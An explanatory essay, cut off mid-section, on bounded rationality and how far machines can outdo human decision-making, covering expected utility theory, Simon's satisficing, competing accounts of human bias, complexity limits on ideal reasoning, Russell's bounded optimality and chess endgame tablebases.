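# Bounded Rationality and How Far Machines Can Come Closer to Ideal Decision-Making than Humans

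## Bounded rationality and the ideal it is measured against

Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent with limited time, memory, information and computing power. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the term in 1957. Researchers in economics, psychology, philosophy and computer science have since applied it to many accounts of how people and machines choose when they cannot work out the best choice. The term implies a comparison with unbounded rationality, which most of these researchers define using expected utility theory, an idea that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. To find out whether machines decide better than people, and by how much, researchers need a version of that ideal that yields numbers.

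### Expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, added up. If an action can lead to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and u(x) is the value of an outcome to the person choosing, then

expected utility = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* has a convenient pair of gambles. Gamble A loses €10 or wins €20, with equal chances. Gamble B has the same two outcomes but loses two times out of three. For someone who cares only about money, and to whom every euro matters equally:

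- A is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5
- B is worth ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0

The ideal decision is the action with the highest expected utility given the information available, with no limit on computation. In this example, it is A. Regret is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action chosen, so choosing B has a regret of 5 and choosing A has a regret of zero.

The outcome does not change those figures. Half the people who take A will lose €10, and a third of those who take B will win €20, but A is still the better choice. Decision quality here means how good a choice was given what the chooser could know at the time, not how it turned out.

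Utility can measure the value of things other than money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the standard way of measuring it with three holidays. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok is worth ¾. If Amsterdam is worth 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok is worth 4. Both scales are valid because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The method provides no way to compare one traveller's scale with another's, which makes it hard to compare decision-makers by utility. The practical solution is to compare their results on an external score, such as games won, diagnoses missed or profit.

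### What the axioms require, and why breaking them counts as irrational

It isn't obvious that a sensible person should multiply values by probabilities and add. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument in 1944. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions already chooses as if maximising expected utility:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
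- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery between A and some third option is at least as good as the same lottery with B in A's place.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known, as they are in roulette, but few real decisions have known probabilities. Peter Fishburn explains in a review of the field that their theory bypasses personal probability, and that Leonard Savage then used it to derive his own theory of 1954. Savage's axioms govern preferences between acts whose results depend on the true state of the world. They too require a complete and transitive ranking, and they include the "sure-thing principle": if two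 acts would have the same result when some event occurs, that shared result must not affect which act the person prefers. Preferences that satisfy all the axioms reveal a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on rain tomorrow than on a fair coin landing heads treats rain as more likely than not.

The usual argument for calling violations irrational is that they leave the violator worse off by her own standards. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a 1955 example in which a dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers assistant to full because it pays a lot more, associate to assistant because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and full to associate for the same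 reason. Starting with the full professorship, she pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to move to associate, and another $20 to move back to full. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. Since every swap followed from her preferences, the fault must lie in them.

Gustafsson grants that an agent who foresaw the whole sequence of trades would turn one down, which defeats the simple money pump. He constructs others that work against agents with foresight. He thinks these arguments succeed for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

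Many philosophers deny that rationality demands completeness, the ability to rank any two options. They question whether a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to expected utility theory: incommensurable goods of this sort, infinite values, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Expected utility is the prevailing standard, but it is disputed. The disputes hardly matter in a game with agreed rules and an agreed score, but they matter more when a decision trades one kind of good against another.

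A person can also be consistent without being right. Someone who is certain that the earth is flat, and bets accordingly, can satisfy every axiom. Tests of consistent choice, which researchers now give to language models as well as to people, would not detect the false belief.

### Simon's objection

Savage noticed a problem with his own theory, which requires a person to act on everything that follows logically from what she knows. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wanted the theory to account for the cost of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

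In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon criticized the idea of "economic man", who knows the relevant facts, has stable and well-ordered preferences, and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations, or could perform them, in situations of any complexity. He admitted that his evidence was introspection and casual observation, and that he could not rule out that the unconscious mind decides better than the conscious one.

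In his simpler alternative, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. Simon later named this satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice". The threshold, called the seller's aspiration level, rises when good offers come easily and falls when they don't, so the search eventually ends.

Simon's appendix shows that his house seller is closer to the ideal than one might expect, because the ideal seller uses a threshold too. Her acceptance price on any day equals the amount she can expect to get by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that each day brings one offer, $12,000 or $18,000 with equal chances, and that she must sell by Wednesday. On Wednesday she takes whatever comes, which averages $15,000. On Tuesday she should therefore refuse $12,000 and accept $18,000, which makes waiting until Tuesday worth ½ × 18,000 + ½ × 15,000 =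 $16,500. That is her acceptance price on Monday. To work backwards from the last day like this, she needs the probability of every later offer. Simon's seller doesn't have those probabilities, so he starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

The saving is larger in chess. Simon estimated that a middle-game position allows about 10²⁴ legal variations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. He analyzed two such positions by looking for a good move rather than the best one, and examined fewer than 100 variations in each. But nobody using this method knows how much better the best move would have been.

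Simon distinguished the question of how an organism should act given its limits from the question of how its capabilities could grow so that it acts better when judged by a more complete model. Satisficing answers the first question, and machines are mainly relevant to the second. He also expected machines' abilities to be uneven. He wrote that if a person and a computer took the same broad intelligence test, each would look like a genius on the parts where the other looked like a moron.

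### Three readings of human error

Psychologists largely agree that people depart from expected utility theory, but they disagree about what those departures are. The answer affects how much a machine could improve on human decisions.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky interpreted people's departures from the ideal as biases, meaning systematic errors. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness to a night-time accident says that the cab was Blue, and tests show that he identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. When asked how likely it is that the cab was Blue, most people answer 80%, because they go by the witness and ignore how rare Blue cabs are. Out of 100 cabs, he would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. So when he reports Blue, he is right 12 times in 29, or about 41% of the time.

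This reading distinctively predicts that choices will change with the description even when the facts stay the same. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test, 72% of respondents preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a ⅓ chance of saving 600. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. Because such errors go in the same direction, averaging many people's answers will not cancel them out. Some of the wider literature on bias has failed to replicate. The central findings have held up better, though sometimes with smaller effects. For example, Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, while a 2024 meta-analysis cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality reports a mean of 1.97 and a median of 1.69.

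Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, objects that a biased rule can work well in the right surroundings. His standard example is "take-the-best". To judge which of two cities is larger, a person checks clues in order of reliability (does it have a top-league football team?), stops at the first one that separates the two cities, and ignores the rest. In contests that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran in 1999, simple rules like this predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method, particularly when there were few examples to learn from. This can happen because a flexible model fitted to a small sample also fits its chance patterns, while a rigid rule's errors vary less from sample to sample and are sometimes smaller overall.

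Only Gigerenzer's school predicts that more information can make a judgement worse. A related prediction, for which there is decent evidence, is that people should make fewer errors when a problem is presented in the form in which they normally meet it. Many people rate it more probable that a woman called Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true. In a 1988 experiment, asking about frequencies instead of probabilities cut the share of subjects making this error from 77% to 27%. The case for take-the-best itself looks weaker. The early contests left out standard machine-learning methods, which later did just as well, and somebody has to work out the order of the clues before the rule can save any effort.

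The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths see many of the same departures as good use of limited mental resources. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, describes their idea, resource rationality, as choosing the way of thinking that gives the highest expected utility after a deduction for the computation it requires. He applies it to people's habit of overestimating shark attacks and plane crashes. A person who evaluates an action by imagining a handful of outcomes, each as often as it occurs, will usually miss the rare disaster. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, it takes 38 imagined pulls to bring the chance of never imagining the bullet below one in a thousand. (Griffiths gives a figure of about 51, which corresponds to one in ten thousand.) Someone who can imagine only a few outcomes should instead sample them in proportion to their probability multiplied by the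 absolute value of their utility. If an action has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining 1, the weights are 10 and 0.99, so the disaster should make up about 91% of the imagined outcomes.

This reading therefore predicts, unlike the other two, that people should overweight events in proportion to their stakes, whether the events are wonderful or terrible. Kahneman and Tversky attribute the same fears to whatever is vivid or recent. Resource rationality also implies that errors should shrink when thinking takes less time and effort. Its weakness is that a researcher who sets the penalty for time and effort after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look rational, so the theory makes testable predictions only when that penalty is fixed beforehand. When asked why people who know better still eat too much sugar and fat, Griffiths replied that he was not trying to explain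 all poor choices this way.

Each reading is probably right about some tasks, and which one applies affects how much a machine can improve on human decisions. Where people neglect a base rate, a program that does the arithmetic improves on them immediately. Where data are scarce and a simple rule is already close to the best predictor, extra computing power helps little. Where people take shortcuts because thinking takes time and effort, the improvement should depend on how much less time and effort the same reasoning takes a machine.

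### Which ideal, and how much of the distance

Critics of a decision often switch between different standards. Imagine guessing 100 flips of a coin known to land heads 70% of the time. Someone who knew each result in advance would get all 100 right. The ideal guesser, who has only the available information, says heads every time and gets about 70 right. A third standard is the best that a particular machine could do with its own memory and speed, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls bounded optimality.

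The ceiling on a task is the best score any decision-maker could reach with the information available, which is 70 here. The other 30 points are irreducible error, which remains however good the reasoning because the outcome is partly random or depends on facts nobody can observe. Judging the guesser against 100 would blame her for 30 mistakes she could not have avoided. New information can raise a ceiling, as when a new blood test reveals something doctors could not see before.

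With a ceiling in hand, one can express a machine's advantage as the share of the human shortfall that it removes:

share removed = (machine score − human score) ÷ (ceiling − human score)

If people score 70, the machine scores 85 and the ceiling is 90, the machine has closed 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 of the gap between the human score and the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100, the same scores give a share of 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. A claim that a machine has closed "most of the gap" therefore depends on an estimate of the ceiling, and assuming a ceiling of 100 will usually understate the share. The estimate matters most where people already score well. If people score 88 and the machine scores 89, the share is one half with a ceiling of 90 and one quarter with a ceiling of 92.

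The ceiling on performance is hard to estimate outside solved games. For some perception tasks, machine-learning researchers have used human performance as a stand-in for the lowest possible error. That may be reasonable for recognising objects, but it makes the formula useless because it assumes the human shortfall is zero.

The score itself can also be misleading. If fewer than 3% of card transactions are fraudulent, a program that approves all of them is more than 97% accurate but catches no fraud. A common score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

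If 80% is exactly right, her score over many such events will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain the event will happen gets 0.20. Nobody can expect to beat 0.16 without knowing more about the individual events, and a perfect score of zero would require knowing every outcome in advance. The ceiling, in the sense used here, is therefore 0.16, even though lower scores are better on this scale.

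That leaves the human score. The human baseline is the people a machine is compared with, and the time, tools and information they were allowed. Take the machine that scores 85 under a ceiling of 90, and vary only the people (the scores are invented):

| Human baseline | Human score | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 70 | 0.75 |
| Expert | 80 | 0.50 |
| Team of experts | 84 | 0.17 |
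| Expert with software | 87 | −0.67 |

Depending on the row, the same machine removes three quarters of the shortfall or loses outright, and the right row depends on whom the machine would replace in practice. The last row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because simple tools can help experts a good deal. Paul Meehl's 1954 review found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than clinicians' intuition, and Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas with crude, unoptimised weights could do so. In fields like these, experts who are willing to use the formula are harder for a machine to beat than unaided experts.

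Test conditions also affect how rational people appear. People look close to optimal when pointing at a target but poor when choosing between gambles on paper. Jarvstad and colleagues (2013) gave people both kinds of task, along with mental arithmetic, under matched conditions and found that the difference came largely from how researchers had scored performance.

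## Why machines can come closer to the ideal, and why none can reach it

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind bounded optimality, expects machines to make better decisions than people one day. He also holds that no machine can make ideal decisions, even in chess. These claims are compatible, but the reasons machines can't reach the ideal affect how much better than people we should expect them to become.

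### Russell's argument

Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides, puts the argument in two lines: AI systems will eventually make better decisions than humans, taking into account more information and looking further into the future. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Machines can take in more of the relevant information than people can.
2. Machines can look further ahead, working out more of the consequences of each option.
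3. Decisions that use more information and look further ahead are usually better.
4. Machines that can do this on a game board will eventually do it in the real world, where they have to learn the rules and cannot see many of the facts.
5. So machines will eventually make better real-world decisions than people.

The claim about information is the easiest to accept. Russell (2022) observed in *If We Succeed* that language systems process thousands of times more text in a few days than any person has ever read, but that their understanding was brittle and often parrot-like. He was describing GPT-3's generation, so the criticism is dated, but a system can still take in a text without making good use of it.

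Step 3 is true often enough to be useful, but it has exceptions. Gigerenzer's simple rules sometimes beat methods that use more information, and extra records don't help if they all lack the outcome that matters, as can happen with bail decisions. Looking ahead also requires a decent model of what each action leads to. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-step sequence right about 60% of the time and a twenty-step sequence about 36%. Running the same model on a faster computer would not make its predictions more accurate.

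Russell worries most about objectives. In the slides, he warns of systems that are extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. Looking further ahead could make such a system's results worse.

The step from board games to the world is the hardest to assess. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, points out that nobody can maximise utility even on a chessboard, a tiny, fully visible piece of the world with known rules. Outside it, a decision-maker doesn't know all the rules, sees only part of what is going on, and shares the world with a huge number of other players.

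Machines can now handle much larger decision problems. Russell notes that older methods from economics and operations research typically handled problems with up to a million states, while reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, has handled backgammon (10¹⁹ positions) and Go (10¹⁷⁰). But a Go program is given the rules and can play as many practice games as its owners will pay for, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient a million times to see what works.

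Russell has a more general argument for the word "eventually". He asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. That seems a good reason to think better decision-makers are possible, but it doesn't establish when they might be built or how much better they would be. In 2022 he thought more data and computing power would not be enough, and that the field still needed conceptual breakthroughs in areas such as decision-making over long timescales.

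### Human and machine capacity in numbers

Psychologists measure short-term memory in chunks, where a chunk is anything a person treats as one unit, such as a familiar word. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports that George Miller put the capacity at seven chunks, give or take two, and that Nelson Cowan later revised it to four, give or take one. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that people recalled about three chunks, however long the list was, when Chen and Cowan stopped them from silently rehearsing it.

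The nearest equivalent in a language model is the context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation for the model it released in September 2026, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which up to 922,000 can be input. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read those pages.

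The two capacities are not directly comparable. An experienced doctor holds only a few chunks in mind, but each may stand for a pattern she took years to learn. A model with a fact somewhere in 1,500 pages may not give it the right weight.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An advanced typist, for example, types two words a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. The typist slows sharply when copying random letters.

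To separate perception from finger movement, Zheng and Meister looked at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and a record-holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in about 11.8 bits a second. Their other estimates vary more than the headline suggests:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
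| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The senses gather about a billion bits a second, so even at the top of this range, almost none of what they collect affects what the person does. At 10 bits a second, someone who absorbed information day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

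These rates leave out things that matter for decisions. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the measure counts only how much uncertainty about the task's result a person removes each second. For example, it counts which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

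The rate also has little to do with how good a choice is. Picking one of 35 chess moves takes about 5.1 bits, which a person could deliver in half a second, but finding the right move can take half an hour. This is partly because people think serially. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

Machine speed is uneven too. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second at its highest effort setting, which is roughly 40 words a second, or twenty times the typist's speed. But at that setting it takes 214 seconds to start its answer, compared with about 2.5 seconds at its lowest. Both delays are much shorter than the time a person needs to read a 1,000-page file, but too long for a driver who sees a child step into the road.

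Comparing how many operations brains and machines perform is even less informative. *Artificial Stupidity* reports one estimate that replicating human function would take 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and another, credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that the brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand. Even if researchers agreed on one, it wouldn't measure how well anyone decides, which depends on which operations the brain or machine performs and what information it has. For example, a computer could add the same column of figures a trillion times without improving any decision.

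### What a thousand times more computation buys

Chess makes it possible to put a rough value on a thousandfold difference. Assume 35 legal moves at every turn, and count each player's turn separately. Looking two turns ahead means examining 35² = 1,225 positions. Four turns ahead there are 1.5 million, and six turns ahead 1.8 billion. If a program looks at everything, the extra depth x that it gets from 1,000 times more computation satisfies 35ˣ = 1,000, so

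x = ln 1,000 ÷ ln 35 = 6.91 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 1.9 turns

That is less than one more move by each side.

Programs can do better by skipping lines of play that cannot change the choice, a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has already found a move that guarantees a draw. It then looks at a second move and finds a reply that wins the game for the opponent. It can drop the second move without checking the other 34 replies, because that move is already worse than a draw. How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. With ideal ordering, it examines roughly the square root of the full number of positions, so the same thousandfold increase lets it look about 3.9 turns further ahead, twice as many as without pruning.

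When the number of possibilities grows exponentially, a steady exponential rise in computing power can produce only slow, steady gains. In chess, ten doublings over twenty years multiply computing power by about 1,000, which lets a plain search look only two to four turns further ahead. Other problems have different growth rates, and measured returns to computing power differ from task to task. Zheng and Meister write that machines will excel at every task people now perform simply because computing power doubles every two years, but that doesn't follow.

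Russell says that a chess program can look along billions of lines, while a person looks along a few dozen at most. If the difference is a hundred-million-fold, it adds only about 5.2 turns of full look-ahead, which helps explain why good human players once held their own against machines that examined far more positions. A few extra turns can still decide a game, since a player may lose a queen in them. A program can also improve without searching everything, by judging positions more accurately or choosing more carefully which lines to follow.

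### Problems that no program solves quickly every time

Chess has a fixed board, but computer scientists have also studied how the difficulty of a decision grows with the size of the problem. They call a problem tractable if some program solves every case of it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³ for a problem of size n. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, including many puzzles and scheduling tasks for which decades of work have produced none. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is known as P ≠ NP.

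Several parts of ideal decision-making turn out to be at least this hard, or hard in a related way:

- **Working out probabilities from evidence.** A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which depend directly on which and a table of probabilities for each. It might record how often meningitis causes a stiff neck, and a doctor would use it in reverse, to find the probability of meningitis given a stiff neck. With 30 yes-or-no facts there are already over a billion combinations. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation doesn't rescue the general case: even getting a probability within a fixed margin of the truth, given some evidence, is NP-hard. Networks without loops are much easier.
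- **Planning when some facts stay hidden.** A robot that can't see round corners must choose actions for what they reveal as well as for what they achieve, and its plan has to cover every sequence of things it might observe. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that, even with a limited number of steps, this belongs to the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory (PSPACE-complete, in the jargon), which most experts think are harder still than the NP problems. With no limit on the number of steps, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that no program can always determine whether a good enough plan exists, however long it runs.
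- **Finding a Nash equilibrium.** This is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. John Nash proved that every finite game has one if players may randomise. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that finding it is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, where a solution certainly exists but nobody knows a fast general way to locate it. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended this to games with two players. Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss escape the result, although they can still be too big to solve.

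These difficulties can persist even when the decision itself is small, as Liu (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. In Liu's model, the decision-maker has a short, fixed list of actions and a short list of possible states of the world, and she knows the value of each action in each state. She receives a signal, such as the result of a drug safety test. She understands the process that generates the signal, but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state, so she has to work that out.

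Under a standard complexity assumption, no fast method always finds the best action, even when only two signals are possible. The evidence can lie so close to the point where the best action changes that a tiny error in a probability leads to the wrong choice. The only exception is when a single action is best in every state, so the decision-maker can ignore the signal.

Accepting a merely good action doesn't help as much as one might expect. Suppose, as an illustration, that a doctor can treat a patient or wait, with these values:

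| | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 |
| Wait | 2 | 10 |

A doctor who ignores all tests and always treats gets the full value from ill patients and 60% of the possible value from healthy ones, so she is sure of at least 60%. Liu's theorem implies that no fast method without randomness can guarantee even slightly more than that after every result of every possible test. If the doctor instead treats each patient with probability two-thirds, she raises the guarantee to about 73% in expectation, but no fast method that uses randomness can guarantee even slightly more than that.

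She may only want to do well on average. If half the patients are ill, always treating gives an average of 8, while perfect knowledge would give 10. Liu shows that no fast method can guarantee, across all possible tests, more than 8 ÷ 10 = 80% of the best achievable average. This result depends on a stronger assumption than the previous one, which some cryptography also relies on.

The doctor can get around this problem when the test has a limited number of possible results. She can simulate the test many times for both an ill patient and a healthy one, count how often each result appears, and take the action that works best according to those counts. With high probability, this comes as close to the best average as she likes, without matching it exactly. The number of simulations she needs rises in proportion to the number of possible results, and halving the shortfall takes four times as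 many. Liu's paper is dated 31 August 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proofs.

### What hardness leaves open

All these theorems concern the worst case. Liu states that they don't imply that every signal is hard to interpret, since many real processes have a structure that allows shortcuts. Checking the logic of a computer chip is also intractable in the worst case, yet Russell says designers routinely verify a chip before production. Conversely, a method that counts as fast in theory can be too slow to use.

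The theorems also apply to people, assuming that brains have no fast method for problems that computers can't solve quickly. They imply that no one can reach the ideal, but not how much closer one decision-maker can come than another. If a perfect score is 100, people might score 98 and a machine 99, or people might score 40 and the machine 99. Some researchers argue that people are already near the limit in forecasting world events, but testing that requires comparing actual forecasts, because complexity theory can't settle it.

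Hardness could matter more when somebody tries to exploit it. Liu points out that for any fast method there is some process whose signals it can't interpret well, and suggests that a sender might deliberately make information hard to extract. A company that publishes a needlessly complicated disclosure may already be doing this to its investors. Software that reads faster would help with many such documents, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

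### Bounded optimality and deciding what to think about

If no machine can calculate the ideal decision, it isn't much use telling engineers to build one that always takes it. Russell's response was to change what they should aim for. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must do best on average in the environments where the machine will work. For a machine M and a class of environments E, write V(p, M, E) for the average value that M achieves in E when it runs program p. Then

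bounded-optimal program = the p, among all programs M can run, with the highest V(p, M, E)

Russell prefers this target because it always exists, but it can be hard to find. A machine with one kilobyte of memory can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different bit patterns, a number with 2,467 digits, so nobody could try them all as programs. Russell suggests starting with very restricted machines and environments, where researchers can work out the best program.

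The definition also makes clear that resource rationality, the view that people use limited mental resources well, does not imply that people are hard to beat. Even if a person runs the best possible program for a human brain, a mediocre program on a machine with more memory might still beat her.

Part of any good program is deciding which computations to do. Russell calls this rational metareasoning: do the computations that you expect to improve the final decision as quickly as possible. Suppose a chess player estimates move A at 5 points and move B at 4. A minute's thought about B would reveal that it is really worth either 7 or 1, with equal chances. Half the time she would switch to B and gain 2 points over A, and otherwise she would stick with A, so

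value of thinking = ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 point

She should think about B if a minute on the clock is worth less than 1 point to her, and play A now if it is worth more. She should not think about a third move that is worth at most 3, however uncertain she is about it, because nothing she learns could change her choice.

People do much of this without instruction. Russell remarks that a chess player doesn't bother to work out how she would win after a stupid reply her opponent is unlikely to make. He reports that he used metareasoning to control game-tree search and got very good results.

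Deciding whether a thought is worth having also takes thought, which creates a regress similar to the paradox that worried Savage. Bounded optimality deals with this by scoring the whole program, including the time it spends choosing what to think about. A quick rule for allocating effort can then score higher than a more accurate one that uses up the available time.

Current language models include a crude way to choose how much thinking a problem deserves. OpenAI's documentation lists five effort settings for GPT-6 Astra, from low to max, and the user makes part of that judgement by picking one. Too high a setting wastes minutes on an easy question.

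### How much room is there above people?

Luke Muehlhauser argues in *Plenty of Room Above Us* that human intelligence is not a natural plateau and that there is vast room for improvement. Evolution stopped where it did for reasons such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal, and machines don't have those constraints. He notes that nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second or slower, and that a machine can pass them about four million times faster. The brain also can't quickly perform a computation that needs more than about a hundred sequential steps, but a computer can. Engineers can also keep adding hardware to a machine or edit its program directly.

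This is a good argument against expecting progress to halt at the human level. It is a weaker guide to the size of the improvement, because these are mostly advantages in machinery, and sending signals four million times faster doesn't make decisions four million times better. Muehlhauser also lists rationality as an advantage, arguing that engineers can build machines around computable approximations of ideal Bayesian reasoning. The results of Dagum and Luby, and now of Liu, show that even good approximations are unattainable in the general case. Some machines may well reason more consistently than people, but that needs testing.

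Stuart Armstrong's *humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* scores agents on wealth, happiness, friendship and the other things people want, with a random agent at 0 and an unboundedly rational one at 1. The unbounded agent could work out new biology from physics and a few research articles, cure several diseases, and become rich and admired. Armstrong guesses that a human scores perhaps 1/10¹⁰⁰ or less.

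Armstrong then measures the same people by how improbable their results would be if they acted at random. If walking to a door takes twenty actions, and a random agent has an even chance of getting each one right, its chance of reaching the door is about one in a million, or 20 bits of improbability. Reaching the best 1/10¹⁰⁰ of all outcomes takes about 332 bits, roughly the total for seventeen such walks. By this measure, people look extremely rational. Armstrong concludes that the question of how rational humans are cannot be answered without specifying the comparison and the measure.

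A commenter on the post objected that nobody is irrational for failing to fly away from a lion, and that we should judge people within their limits. The reply was that "within the limits of their intelligence" can excuse any error. Both have a point. Judging people only within their limits hides what a machine with different limits could gain, but Armstrong's scale doesn't show that gain either. If a person scored 1/10¹⁰⁰ and a machine did a billion times better, the machine would score 1/10⁹¹ and remove almost none of the shortfall, even though the improvement might be very valuable to its owner. People would be within a factor of ten of the best score any physical machine could reach if that score were 1/10⁹⁹, but far from it if it were 1/1,000. The scale doesn't distinguish these two cases because it compares people only with the ideal score of 1.

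Although no machine can reach the ideal, it still sets an upper bound on performance, and that bound is useful when it is low. In the coin-guessing game, someone who always says heads already has the best possible strategy, so a machine could not help them. A bound as high as Armstrong's is less useful because most of the improvement it allows may require more computation than anyone will ever have.

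## Chess: human and machine error measured against perfect play

Computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with only a few pieces left, so researchers can count exactly how often people go wrong in these positions. For positions with more pieces, they have to judge moves using a strong program, which is less reliable.

### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase lists every position with a given number of pieces (kings included), along with the result if both sides play perfectly. Programmers build it backwards:

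1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Whatever remains unmarked is a draw.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, which a smaller, finished table already covers.

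This gives a true upper limit on performance because the computer has followed every line of play to its end and doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. Chess also has no irreducible error. Both players see the whole board and the game involves no chance, so a perfect player would never make a move that worsens the result.

Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ of them. There are almost 100 times as many positions with eight pieces. *Op1*, an announcement by the chess website Lichess, describes a partial eight-piece table for positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path. The table takes up 63 tebibytes and includes only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that arise in games. The programmer syzygy doesn't expect a full eight-piece set before the end of 2030 (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). A table for all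 32 pieces is far out of reach, and nobody has proved whether the starting position is a win or a draw.

The tables have exposed errors by some of the best players in history. In 1976 Tigran Petrosian, a former world champion, and Viktor Korchnoi drew a position that was a win for White. Lichess reports that analysts took about thirty years to establish that a single bishop move would draw one ending from the 1984 world championship match.

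### How often people blunder

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to check human moves. They took positions with six pieces or fewer from about 200 million amateur games on an online server and about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. Removing positions that were already lost, where no move can make things worse, left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

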